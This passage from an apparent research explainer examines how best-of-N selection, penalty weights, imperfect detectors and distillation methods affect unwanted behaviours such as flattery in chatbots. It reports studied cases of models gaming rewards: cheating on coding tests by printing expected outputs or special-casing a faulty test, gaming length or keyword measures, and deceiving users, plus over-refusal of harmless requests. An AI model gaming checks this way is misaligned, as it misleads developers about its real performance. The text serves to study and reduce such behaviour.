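| 1 | −1.22 | 1.22 |
| 2 | −1.80 | 0.42 |
| 3 | −1.95 | 0.07 |

Papadatos and Freedman's rule corresponds to λ = 0.75 here. With normally distributed scores, it lowers S whenever the correlation is below 0.75, which leaves a wide margin for error. S falls by only 0.38 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.6, but by 1.53 at −0.3. When the correlation is negative, selection lowers S even without a penalty, similar to the Starling-RM result.

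Real scores are often not normally distributed, and the top of the ranking can behave differently from the average. A yes-or-no flag isn't normally distributed either, but it allows a simpler calculation. Suppose the rewards of flattering and clean comments have the same distribution, except that the flattering ones are shifted upwards by 0.4. Subtracting a penalty of λ = 0.4 from the reward of every flattering comment makes the two distributions identical, so selection no longer favours either group at any N. Selection increases flattery if λ is smaller than 0.4 and reduces it if λ is larger.

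Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest sufficient penalty for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For one prompt, it is

λ = (1/β) × log(average of e^(βR) among agreeing responses / average of e^(βR) among correcting responses)

or zero if this is negative. Here β measures how strongly training pursues the reward. In the example above, the formula gives 0.4 for every β. When the two distributions have different shapes, the answer depends on β because strong optimization gives more weight to the highest rewards.

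This penalty only stops sycophancy from rising above its rate in the base model, so removing the behaviour requires a larger penalty. The required λ also differs between prompts. Shapira and colleagues consider a separate λ for each prompt too resource-intensive and unlikely to generalize, so they propose a single value that prevents a rise on average. With that value, sycophancy could still increase on the prompts where the reward favours it most. They did not test the penalty experimentally.

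Jiang and colleagues tested several penalty weights while training an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. The prompt said that printing the expected outputs counted as success, so the model readily learned to cheat. The task reward R was 1 for passing the visible tests and 0 for failing, and a probe supplied a cheating score between 0 and 1. The table gives results on new problems. All the models in it were trained on the same mixture of problems, some of which a model could pass only by cheating.

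| Penalty weight λ | Passing solutions that cheat | Attempts that pass honestly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% |
| 10 | 3% | 27% |

With λ = 0.5, a cheat that the probe flags with full confidence still earns a reward of 0.5, while an honest failure earns 0. The penalty removes this advantage only once λ reaches 1. At λ = 1, cheating disappeared after longer training. In separate runs without the impossible problems, λ = 2 was enough to reduce the cheating share to 2 per cent.

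The same arithmetic would apply to best-of-N sampling, but if every honest attempt fails and λ is above 1, an honest failure wins, and the developer would fine-tune the model on a program that doesn't work. The developer would do better to drop such prompts by also requiring the winner to pass.

### The cost in quality of a large penalty

For varied responses with no ties, the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling depends only on N, so raising λ doesn't move the winners any further from the base model. A higher λ uses more of the same selection to reduce the behaviour and less to improve quality. In the normal example, raising λ from 0 to 0.3 lowers R by only 0.10 standard deviations and prevents S from rising at all. Raising it from 0.75 to 2 lowers R by 1.10 standard deviations. When λ is above about 3.3, the winner has a lower quality score on average than a single random response.

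With a yes-or-no flag, the loss in quality has a limit, because increasing λ has no effect once every clean response outranks every flagged one. The limit depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose quality is normally distributed and unrelated to the flag, and N is 32. If 30 per cent of responses show the behaviour, about 22 clean candidates remain, and the average gain in quality falls only from 2.07 to about 1.9 standard deviations. If 90 per cent show it, about three remain and the gain falls to roughly 0.8. A developer can recover some of this loss by drawing more samples.

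Experiments with trained models have produced different results on how severe the trade-off is. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that safety and helpfulness were negatively correlated across all training configurations, with an R² of 0.77. Training for both at once only moved the model to another point on the same line, even though the training data included models that scored highly on both. That study trained on pairs of better and worse responses, so it isn't a direct test of penalised selection. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) makes the related theoretical point that once reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is close to the best achievable average reward, making bad outputs less likely must reduce that reward.

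Models trained to avoid unsafe answers often refuse harmless requests too. Mu and colleagues found that a model trained with their rule-based reward was about as safe as one trained on human safety comparisons, but refused far fewer harmless requests. Their rules penalised the model for refusing requests it should answer. Similarly, a reward that penalises flattery could also penalise unjustified harshness.

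Yuan and colleagues also avoided much of the trade-off by having their helpfulness score give credit for safe alternatives and clear explanations when the model can't fully answer. In a controlled comparison with refusal-based training, human reviewers rated 90 per cent of the new model's responses safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's response more helpful 53 per cent of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30 per cent, with ties making up the rest. Because the two models differed in their whole safety-training method, the comparison doesn't show how much the product formula contributed.

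A fall in R is a real loss only if R measures quality correctly. Baldo and colleagues trained one model on a reward model's score alone and another with a penalty (λ = 0.5) for each unwanted behaviour that a language model had identified during training. In a counselling task, the penalised model ended with a lower reward-model score, 0.92 against 1.00, but scored higher on an outside benchmark, 3.84 against 3.39. The same happened in creative writing. Without penalties, about 60 per cent of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Most of the reward lost under the penalties therefore probably did not reflect better writing or counselling.

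Searching for a suitable λ takes little compute with best-of-N sampling. Jiang and colleagues had to train new models for each weight, but a developer using best-of-N can score one set of candidates and re-rank it for each value of λ. Before fine-tuning, they can compare the top-ranked candidates for each value by how often the behaviour appears and by a measure of quality other than R.

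## What happens when the reward or the detector is wrong

A detector's recall is the share of responses showing the unwanted behaviour that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean responses that it flags. Missing an unwanted response usually does more harm than flagging a clean one, because the missed response is ranked against the clean ones without a penalty.

### A worked example

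Suppose a chatbot flatters in 30 per cent of its comments on every poem, and the detector has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. Out of 1,000 comments, 300 flatter, and the detector misses 30 of those. It also wrongly flags 35 of the 700 clean comments, which leaves 665. So 30 of the 695 unflagged comments, or about 4.3 per cent, still flatter.

The example assumes that the penalty is large enough to rank every flagged comment below every unflagged one, that the samples are independent, and that the detector is equally accurate on every poem. The share of winners that flatter then depends on how the quality score ranks the flattering comments the detector misses against the clean ones. The table gives this share for two cases.

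| Samples per poem | Quality score treats missed and clean comments alike | Missed comments always outscore clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 12% | 14% |
| 4 | 5% | 12% |
| 8 | 4.3% | 22% |
| 12 | 4.3% | 31% |
| 32 | 4.3% | 62% |

In the first case, the rate falls as N grows until the samples almost always include an unflagged comment, and then stays at 4.3 per cent. With a perfect detector, it would keep falling as p^N.

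In the second case, one missed comment among the N samples is enough to win. Each sample has a 3 per cent chance of being one, so the rate is

1 − 0.97^N

plus a small chance that the detector flags all N samples and a flattering one wins anyway. The rate reaches its lowest point, about 11 per cent, at N = 3. It passes the original 30 per cent at N = 12, so from then on selection makes flattery more common than it was without a detector.

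Raising λ doesn't help in either case, because missed comments, like clean ones, get no penalty. Eliminating false positives would only reduce the 4.3 per cent to 4.1. A recall of 0.99 would reduce the 4.3 per cent to about 0.4, while a recall of 0.55, like that of the safety threshold in Meta's Llama 2 work, would raise it to 17.

The base rate matters just as much. If the chatbot flatters 90 per cent of the time, the original detector leaves 90 flattering comments and only 95 clean ones unflagged in every 1,000. Nearly half of the unflagged comments are flattering, even though the detector's error rates have not changed.

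The second case is extreme, but a milder version is plausible, since the reward model may score subtle flattery highly while the detector misses it. More generally, training against an imperfect detector can favour the cases it misses.

### Over-optimising a flawed reward

The rising column in the table is an example of over-optimisation. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes its characteristic sign as a measured score that rises while an independent measure of quality falls. Some errors in a reward do not cause this. For example, adding the same constant to every score does not change which sample best-of-N selects, because the method uses only the ranking.

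Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge a reward model by how often it ranks two typical responses in the wrong order. They prove that when such errors are rare, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is an optimal way to achieve a high win rate. A large N can still cause reward hacking if the reward model is wrong about the few responses it scores highest.

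The N at which quality starts to fall depends on the reward model's training data. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which 25 per cent of the preference labels were wrong, about the rate at which real annotators disagree. Performance fell once N exceeded 16. In the paper's own tests with a reward model trained on limited data, it fell once N exceeded 32.

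Average quality can also improve while the reward model accepts more bad responses. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) had a small language model continue film reviews and counted a continuation as acceptable if a separate sentiment classifier rated it positive. They trained their reward model to recognise acceptable responses as well as to rank them. As N rose from 1 to 32, the average true score of the selected responses improved, but the number of unacceptable selected responses that the reward model passed as acceptable rose from 104 to 210. They attribute this to hard prompts, where nearly every candidate is bad and each extra sample is another chance for a bad response to get a mistakenly high score.

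In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics. They sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed to produce at least one solution that an automatic checker approved and at least one that it rejected. Human experts then re-examined a sample of the approved solutions.

| Attempts needed | Approved solutions that people judged wrong | Judged wrong by a 32-billion-parameter model | Judged wrong by a 72-billion-parameter model |
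|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 12% | 7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24% | 13% |

The cause is the same as in the example where the chatbot flatters 90 per cent of the time. When good responses are rare, the checker's mistakes make up a larger share of what it approves. So a training set is likely to be least reliable on the prompts where the model most needs correcting. The judging models also found far fewer errors than the human experts did, so a developer who checks the winners with a language model may underestimate the problem.

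Rao and colleagues also trained on selected solutions, but used direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of SFT. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses, one better and one worse. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sampling 16 solutions per problem produced three times as many pairs as sampling two, but led to a slightly lower average score on five mathematics benchmarks (20.7 against 21.7). The score before training was 17.9. They blame lucky guesses that the checker approved, but also note that rare solutions require a larger change to the model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the checker's mistakes.

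### Fine-tuning on winners chosen by a faulty reward

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) tested both steps of the procedure, selection and fine-tuning, with deliberately faulty rewards.

In the first experiment, users asked for help with a task and said they would evaluate the answer by a measure that was easy to game, such as its length or whether it contained certain keywords. A judging model scored answers on that measure alone. The researchers drew 50 answers per prompt from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, kept the highest-scoring one, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on the answers they kept. The fine-tuned model gamed the measures more than the original did.

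The second experiment used short Python programming problems. Each prompt included three tests, the first of which was always wrong, and the reward was the number of these tests that a program passed. A correct general solution fails the first test, so it scores at most two. A program that treats the first test as a special case can score three and beat every correct general solution, as in the second case of the worked example. If a model wrote such a program in only 3 per cent of its attempts, a set of 50 samples would include at least one 78 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini on the winners favoured these faulty programs over general solutions.

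In the third experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B-Base, which had no previous training as an assistant, a small amount of SFT to teach it the chat format. They then ran three rounds of expert iteration with a reward for both quality and sycophancy. The model didn't become more sycophantic on ordinary requests, such as ideas for a baby shower, probably because such requests offer little to agree with. It became more sycophantic only on prompts designed to test for sycophancy, so a general test of helpfulness would have missed the change.

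### Sampling under one prompt and training under another

Azarbal and colleagues propose a remedy called recontextualization, which changes the prompts but not the reward. The model generates candidates under a prompt that discourages the behaviour, and the developer selects the one with the highest reward as usual. Before fine-tuning, the developer replaces the prompt with a more permissive one.

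For the poem problem, a developer could ask the chatbot for balanced criticism while sampling, then fine-tune it to give the winning comment in reply to a prompt that allows flattery. The permissive prompt in the sycophancy experiment was an instruction to put user satisfaction first, even if that meant being sycophantic. It can be enough to change one prompt, either by discouraging the behaviour during sampling or by permitting it during training, and leave the other neutral.

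In all three experiments, recontextualization worked better than ordinary training. On the tasks with easily gamed measures, the fine-tuned model gamed those measures less than it had before any training. In the programming experiment, recontextualization generally gave a better balance of correct and faulty programs. In the sycophancy experiment, it produced answers of similar quality with less sycophancy.

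The first of two likely reasons is that the discouraging prompt reduces the unwanted behaviour among the candidates. In the worked example, if the prompt lowered the rate of flattery from 30 to 5 per cent, the chance that eight samples would include a flattering comment the detector misses would fall from about 22 to about 4 per cent. This can't be the whole explanation, because gaming still increased when the researchers used the same discouraging prompt for both sampling and training in the first experiment.

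The second reason is the mismatch between the prompts. If the winning comment is honest, the model learns to be honest even when it has permission to flatter. The model learns to flatter only where a prompt permits it if the winner flatters, and this may not carry over to ordinary prompts. The mismatch has to be in this direction, since reversing the prompts increases hacking.

A commenter on the researchers' post suggested a less reassuring explanation, that the model learns when it can get away with misbehaviour. If so, a prompt that encourages misbehaviour should bring it back. The models did misbehave most under such prompts, but recontextualization also reduced misbehaviour most under them, compared with ordinary training. This is some evidence against the explanation.

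Developers may not need to know exactly how a model will exploit the reward. In the first experiment, a general invitation to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than instructions for gaming the particular task. But developers do need some idea of what might go wrong, because a prompt about something irrelevant didn't help.

The main drawback is that the model may become worse at following instructions. It is trained on responses that don't show the behaviour the prompt was likely to produce, so its responses may come to depend less on the prompt. The table shows this for the sycophancy experiment. IFEval measures whether a model follows precise instructions that a program can check, and AlpacaEval measures the general quality of its answers.

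| Sampling prompt | Training prompt | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before expert iteration | | 60.1 | 23.3 |
| Neutral | Neutral | 57.6 | 31.8 |
| Discourages sycophancy | Neutral | 55.5 | 31.9 |
| Discourages sycophancy | Permits sycophancy | 55.4 | 30.0 |
| Neutral | Permits sycophancy | 55.5 | 29.3 |

Ordinary training lowered the IFEval score by 2.5 points, and recontextualization lowered it by about two more points. Sampling under the discouraging prompt and training under the neutral one did not lower the AlpacaEval score, so it looks like the best of the three versions here.

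Recontextualization can also be slightly harmful when the reward is already good. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, where the detector caught 95 per cent of lies, the model deceived users 4.4 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 6.0 per cent after recontextualization.

### Penalising unusual responses

Other remedies change the selection rule. A reward model is most reliable on responses like those it saw in training, so one option is to lower the score of any response that looks unusual. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes a way of doing this with a second, smaller network. The network learns to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses from the base model. On an unusual response its predictions tend to be worse, and the error becomes the penalty:

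score = R − λ × ‖P − T‖²

T is the reward model's actual activations at one layer, P is the small network's prediction of them, and ‖P − T‖² is the squared distance between them. The reward is penalised for unusualness instead of for the behaviour score. Training the small network requires no labels, only prompts and samples from the base model.

The researchers tested the penalty with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on questions with known answers. They trained the small network only on responses to GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard contains reasoning tasks from other subjects. Each cell in the table gives accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

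| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the accuracy loss at large N on GSM8K and about half of it on BIG-Bench Hard, but only a little on MATH-500. On one GSM8K problem, the response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and did not follow the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. On another problem, the penalty moved a short correct answer from 976th place to first. The reward model looks less useful on the two harder tests, where ignoring it and choosing the most typical response gave better results than combining the two scores.

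The penalty didn't need precise tuning. The researchers put both scores on the same scale and varied the weight from 0 (reward model alone) to 1 (penalty alone). At N = 512, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 71.2 per cent at a weight of 0 to 80.2 at 0.6 and 81.0 at 0.8. The design of the small network mattered more. When it learned to predict the activations of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9 per cent. Larger networks that predicted the activations more accurately gave slightly worse results, because they predicted unusual responses well too.

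These experiments tested selection without fine-tuning, and only on reasoning tasks. The researchers expect the method to carry over to safety, but whether it does depends on the behaviour. The penalty should help against rare responses that exploit the reward model. It probably won't help against a habit of the base model, because habitual responses are typical. If a chatbot flatters in 90 per cent of its comments, an honest comment is unusual, and the penalty could count against it.

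### Penalising distance from the base model

Regularised best-of-N is based on a similar idea, but it compares the candidates with one another. Jinnai and colleagues use the formula

score = R + β × average similarity to the N samples

where β sets the strength of the adjustment. To measure similarity, they convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compare the lists. When β is zero, this is ordinary best-of-N. When β is very large, it selects the response closest to the centre of the group, whatever its reward. The adjustment is equivalent to a penalty on the Wasserstein distance from the base model's samples, which measures how far one would have to move probability, in terms of meaning, to turn one distribution into another.

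A KL penalty might seem the more obvious choice, since it is common in reinforcement learning. But selecting one response y puts all the probability on it, so its KL divergence from the base model is

log(1 / probability of y under the base model)

A measure based on a response's probability depends on the exact wording. "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" count as different outcomes, although they mean the same thing. The measure also grows as a response gets longer, because each additional token lowers the response's probability. Jinnai and colleagues found values from 627 to 5,870 across 128 answers to one question about Broadway actors.

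Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) compared these penalties in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, using 128 responses per prompt and five reward models. To judge which response was better, they treated a sixth reward model as the true standard. The table shows how often each method beat ordinary best-of-N on prompts that test for harmlessness, counting ties as half a win. The second column gives the rank correlation between each reward model and the standard, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

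| Reward model | Rank correlation | Random response | Similarity adjustment | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7% | 62.2% | 46.9% |
| SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3% | 57.1% | 40.4% |
| PairRM | 0.36 | 28.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| OASST | 0.37 | 26.7% | 52.1% | 48.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 7.1% | 49.9% | 47.4% |

With the weakest reward model, the best of 128 responses was slightly worse than one chosen at random. The similarity adjustment helped most with this model and made almost no difference with the best one. On the two other sets of prompts, which mostly tested helpfulness, the adjustment won between 49.0 and 52.5 per cent of the time. It is therefore useful mainly when the reward model is poor, and a better reward model may well help more.

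The KL penalty never did better than ordinary best-of-N, even though the researchers had tuned its strength on separate prompts. The tuning always chose the smallest value they tried, which suggests that the best KL penalty was close to zero. A much simpler rule did better. It penalises very short responses by subtracting β divided by the length of the response, and it won between 49.9 and 54.8 per cent of the time across all the tests. That result may reflect the length preferences of these reward models more than reward hacking in general.

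The similarity adjustment also requires many comparisons. The number grows with the square of N, so 128 samples need about 8,000. Jinnai and colleagues found that the best β ranged from 0.05 to 20 depending on the reward model and the kind of prompt, so a developer needs some trusted scores to tune it, although about ten prompts were enough in their tests. Like the penalty for unusual responses, the adjustment favours whatever the base model does most often, including a common unwanted behaviour.

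Ichihara and colleagues tested only selection, but Jinnai and colleagues also trained models with DPO. The preferred response in each pair was the winner of either regularised or ordinary best-of-N, and the rejected response had the lowest reward. Models trained on the regularised winners scored higher than those trained on the ordinary winners. This result is only indirect evidence about best-of-N distillation, because Jinnai and colleagues used DPO instead of SFT and graded the models with a reward model.

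### Limiting the pressure of selection

A developer can also avoid always choosing the top-ranked response. Sriraman and Block propose a version of best-of-N that chooses at random among the responses above a cut-off. They prove that, with a suitable cut-off, its win rate doesn't get worse as N grows.

This can help in the earlier example, where the reward ranks most flattery at the bottom but puts a little of it in the top 2 per cent. The best of 32 samples flatters 48 per cent of the time there, while a random choice from the top 10 per cent flatters 20 per cent of the time, however many samples the developer draws. Little measured quality is lost, since the random choice scores higher than a fresh sample 95 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the best of 32. But 20 per cent is still a lot of flattery, because the cut-off does not correct the reward.

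Rho and Lee instead make the pass mark stricter as N grows. They collect scores from hard prompts, on which the model rarely writes anything acceptable, and let F(t) be the share of those scores at or below t. A score above zero is meant to be acceptable. The pass mark t for N samples then satisfies

F(t)^N = F(0)

The left side is the chance that all N responses to a hard prompt score at or below the pass mark, and the right side is the chance that a single response scores at or below zero. Drawing more samples therefore gives a hard prompt no better chance of passing. In their film-review test, the pass mark rose from 0.26 for four samples to 0.75 for 32. Using it on two batches of 16 cut the unacceptable winners that passed from 210 to 63, while the average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. When no response passes, a chatbot can decline to answer, and a developer building a training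 set can leave the prompt out.

Yano and colleagues use their theory to decide when to stop sampling. After at least 32 responses, they fit two bell curves to the scores and assume that the curve with the higher average represents correct answers. If the lower curve is wider, they estimate the N at which wrong answers would start to get the top score, and stop once they have reached it. With a reward model that was especially prone to reward hacking, this improved accuracy and reduced the number of samples on the problems where hacking occurred. The method needs no labels, but its assumption would fail if the reward model generally preferred flattery, and it would then treat the flattering responses as correct.

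## Fine-tuning on the selected responses

Selecting the best response to each prompt doesn't change the model itself. Fine-tuning on the selected responses can at best reduce the model's rate of the unwanted behaviour to the rate found in those responses, and only on the training prompts.

### What SFT on the winners optimises

For each prompt, SFT minimises

loss = −log(probability that the student gives the winning response)

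averaged over the training set. The student starts as a copy of the base model. With unlimited training data, the average loss equals

KL(best-of-N ‖ student) + a constant

where KL(A ‖ B) is an average over responses drawn from A. The constant is the entropy of the winners, a measure of how varied they are, which training can't change. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, therefore describe SFT on best-of-N winners as minimising the forward KL divergence. The loss is lowest when the student's distribution matches that of the winners exactly. In the earlier example of a detector that misses a tenth of all flattery, about 4.3 per cent of winners flatter, so a perfectly trained student would also flatter 4.3 per cent of the time. The loss puts no direct constraint on prompts outside the training set.

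Real training sets are limited and often contain one winner per prompt. The model can then reach the lowest possible loss only by memorising that winner, including its accidental features. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studied a related problem with three models. An "oracle" model stood for the ideal, a teacher learned from the oracle, and a student learned from the teacher. When the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of responses, it eventually moved away from the oracle while still getting closer to the teacher. This didn't happen when either the teacher or the student generated new responses during training. More varied prompts or a larger fixed set also helped. The student learned from the teacher's full token probabilities, not from best-of-N winners, but the same problem seems likely with winners because they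 are also an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants. Drawing new winners is probably safer than training repeatedly on the old ones.

### What happens to the rejected responses

SFT has no separate term that lowers the probability of rejected responses. At each position in a winning response, training raises the score of the actual next token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. If a flattering word and an honest word are equally likely and neither is the actual next word, training lowers their scores by the same amount.

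The student also uses the same weights for everything it writes, so making one response more likely can make others more likely too. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, illustrate this with a small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. Training it on a picture of a 4 also makes it more likely to answer "4" for pictures of a 9, because the two look alike. Similarly, training a language model on one response slightly raises the probability of similar responses to that prompt. A warm, honest comment on a poem may share most of its wording with a warm, flattering one, so training on the honest comment could also make the flattering one more likely.

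Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small pretrained model, on only the preferred responses from a public set of human comparisons. The probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses rose together, and some rejected responses ended up more likely than the preferred ones.

Part of that rise probably came from learning the dialogue format, since OPT-350M was not yet a chat model and both sets of responses were dialogue. A chatbot that trains on its own selected responses already knows the format, so the probability of its rejected responses may rise less. Particular rejected responses can also become more likely without the behaviour becoming more common overall, since other responses that show it may become less likely.

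Hong and colleagues' remedy adds a small penalty to the SFT loss:

loss = SFT loss − w × log σ(log(odds of preferred response / odds of rejected response))

The odds of a response are P/(1 − P), where P is its average probability per token. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and w is a weight, typically between 0.1 and 0.25. With the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2, this method raised the win rate on a general test of answer quality to 72 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for SFT alone.

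Ren and Sutherland later found that DPO, which pushes down rejected responses, can make both the better and the worse response in a pair less likely. The lost probability goes mostly to whatever output was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect, and it is strongest when the rejected response was already improbable. If a chatbot nearly always flatters, penalising a rejected response it rarely gives could therefore make flattery even more likely, although they didn't test this case.

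Using the model's own samples reduces the problem, because they tend to be more probable under the model. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes another remedy, extending the earlier fine-tuning data so that rejected responses are less improbable when DPO begins. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) instead weakens the downward push on a rejected response only once that response has become very unlikely. It also warns that a growing gap in likelihood between preferred and rejected responses can be misleading, since both may be becoming less likely.

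SFT on the selected responses avoids the squeezing effect because it ignores the rejected ones. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that removing negative examples puts an upper limit on the objective, which makes training stable. However, the student gets no direct training signal about what was wrong with the rejected responses.

### Other ways to imitate best-of-N

Two studies got weak results from plain SFT on the selected responses. In the BoNBoN paper, Gui and colleagues trained on the best of eight responses and saw only a marginal improvement over the base model. They attribute this to inefficient use of data, since the loss has the right minimum in theory. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, found that SFT gave a poor trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Both papers propose other training objectives, as does BOND.

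**Variational best-of-N** reverses the KL divergence. It minimises

KL(student ‖ best-of-N)

so the average runs over the student's own responses. Suppose that the base model flatters 30 per cent of the time and that perfect selection from eight samples reduces this to 0.007 per cent. The table shows how much each divergence penalises a student that still flatters too often but otherwise matches the winners.

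| Student's rate of flattery | Forward KL (SFT) | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.36 | 2.28 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The reverse divergence is several times larger because the student still produces responses that best-of-N sampling almost never selects. The forward divergence mainly penalises a student for failing to produce what the selected responses contain. Minimising the reverse divergence therefore looks better suited to removing a behaviour, although it can also make a model's responses less varied.

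The method first draws a set of responses to each prompt from the base model and scores them, which makes it possible to estimate the reward quantile U of any new response. The student then writes responses and learns from their estimated quantiles by reinforcement learning. Amini and colleagues show that a close approximation to the objective is to maximise

(N − 1) × average of log U − KL(student ‖ base model)

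N now controls only the strength of training, so a larger N requires no extra samples. In the paper's tests, estimates based on 250 samples per prompt were indistinguishable from those based on 600, and even 32 samples gave competitive results.

The logarithm penalises low-ranked responses heavily. If the penalised reward puts all flattering comments in the bottom 30 per cent, the average of log U is about −2.2 for those comments and −0.5 for the rest. Sessa and colleagues point out that this encourages a model to avoid bad responses more than to produce the very best ones.

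Amini and colleagues first trained a small model to write positive film reviews. They compared methods by how often each gave the highest reward for a given KL divergence. Variational best-of-N accounted for half of these best results, more than any other fine-tuning method. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with N set to 100, and graded the summaries with a separate reward model. Variational best-of-N clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning at low sampling temperatures (less randomness) and roughly matched it at higher ones. Best-of-N sampling itself still did better than every trained model, so the trained models did not keep all the benefit of selection.

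**BOND** combines both directions:

(1 − β) × KL(best-of-N ‖ student) + β × KL(student ‖ best-of-N)

Setting β to 0 gives SFT on the winners, and setting it to 1 gives the reverse objective. Sessa and colleagues compared values of 0, 0.5 and 1 on summarising news articles. With β at 0.5, the student came close to the best-of-N distribution by both measures. Its reward quantiles were similar to those from the reverse objective alone and higher than those from SFT alone.

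The practical version, J-BOND, uses a second copy of the model as a reference, which follows the student slowly. For each prompt, the procedure is as follows:

1. The reference model writes two responses and the student writes one.
2. The student trains by SFT on the better of the two reference responses.
3. If the student's own response scores below both, it receives a reward of −log 16. Otherwise, it receives zero.
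4. The reference model's weights move a small step towards the student's, for example 2 per cent of the way.

The penalty is log 16 so that a median response's average reward equals the logarithm of its quantile, 0.5. A median response scores lower than both reference responses a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4, or log 0.5.

With Gemma 7B, an open Google model, J-BOND achieved a higher reward at a given KL divergence than a standard reinforcement learning method at any of four penalty strengths. Google also used J-BOND to train the released Gemma 1.1 models. Sessa and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter version beat a Mistral model of the same size on safety and instruction following, but the two models differed in much more than the use of J-BOND.

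**BoNBoN** keeps the SFT loss and adds a comparison between the best and worst of the N samples. The extra term is

(increase in log(probability of best / probability of worst) − target)²

where the increase is relative to the base model. Gui and colleagues calculated the target from the best-of-N distribution itself:

target = (N − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1))

For N = 8, this is about 18.1, so the ratio between the two probabilities should grow by a factor of roughly 76 million. That factor is less extreme than it sounds, because the worst of eight samples would almost never be selected from another set.

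A model can satisfy the comparison alone by making both responses less likely, as long as the worst one's probability falls further. In practice, the lost probability tended to move to very long responses. The SFT term prevents this by keeping the best response likely.

Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on dialogue and summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. It reached high win rates with little change in response length, while DPO and a similar method nearly doubled the average length at comparable win rates. The same reward model ranked the training samples and scored the results, so these win rates are not an independent measure of quality.

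The worst sample helps remove flattery only if it is bad because it flatters. In the earlier table of four comments on a poem, the lowest-scoring comment at λ = 1 is the vague praise, not the gushing praise. BoNBoN would then teach the model to avoid vagueness as much as flattery. A developer could instead choose the rejected response by its behaviour score, but the target formula would no longer apply.

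The papers tested all three methods mainly on general quality. The experiments with film reviews come closest to targeting a single trait, and the reward in BOND's news experiment was meant to favour factually consistent summaries. But none of the papers used a penalised reward or reported how often a chatbot showed a specific unwanted behaviour before and after training. The argument for using these methods to remove flattery is therefore based on their objectives and general results.

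### Repeating the cycle

Suppose that fine-tuning works perfectly, so the student's responses have exactly the same distribution as the winners. If a fresh response from the base model has probability F of scoring at or below some level, all N samples do so with probability F^N. This is also the chance that the winner scores at or below that level, which follows from the exact formula in Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. A second round starts from the new model and raises the probability to the power N again:

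(F^N)^N = F^(N²)

After k rounds of best-of-N, the result is the same as after one round of best-of-N^k. For example, two rounds of best-of-8 give the same result as one round of best-of-64, but use 16 samples per prompt instead of 64.

The table extends the earlier examples to repeated rounds. The KL column assumes varied responses with no ties. The next two columns assume perfect selection. The last column uses the detector that misses a tenth of all flattery, and assumes the missed comments always outscore the clean ones.

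| Rounds of best-of-8 | Equivalent N | KL from base model | Flattery, from 90% | Flattery, from 99% | Flattery with flawed detector, from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.20 | 43% | 92% | 22% |
| 2 | 64 | 3.17 | 0.1% | 53% | 86% |
| 3 | 512 | 5.24 | below 0.0001% | 0.6% | above 99.99% |

In theory, repeated rounds can therefore reduce even a very common behaviour, though not one that the model always shows. In the last column, the first round looks like a modest success, but the second makes flattery far more common than it was originally. Each round after the first also adds about 2 nats of KL divergence, so a small N doesn't keep the model close to where it started.

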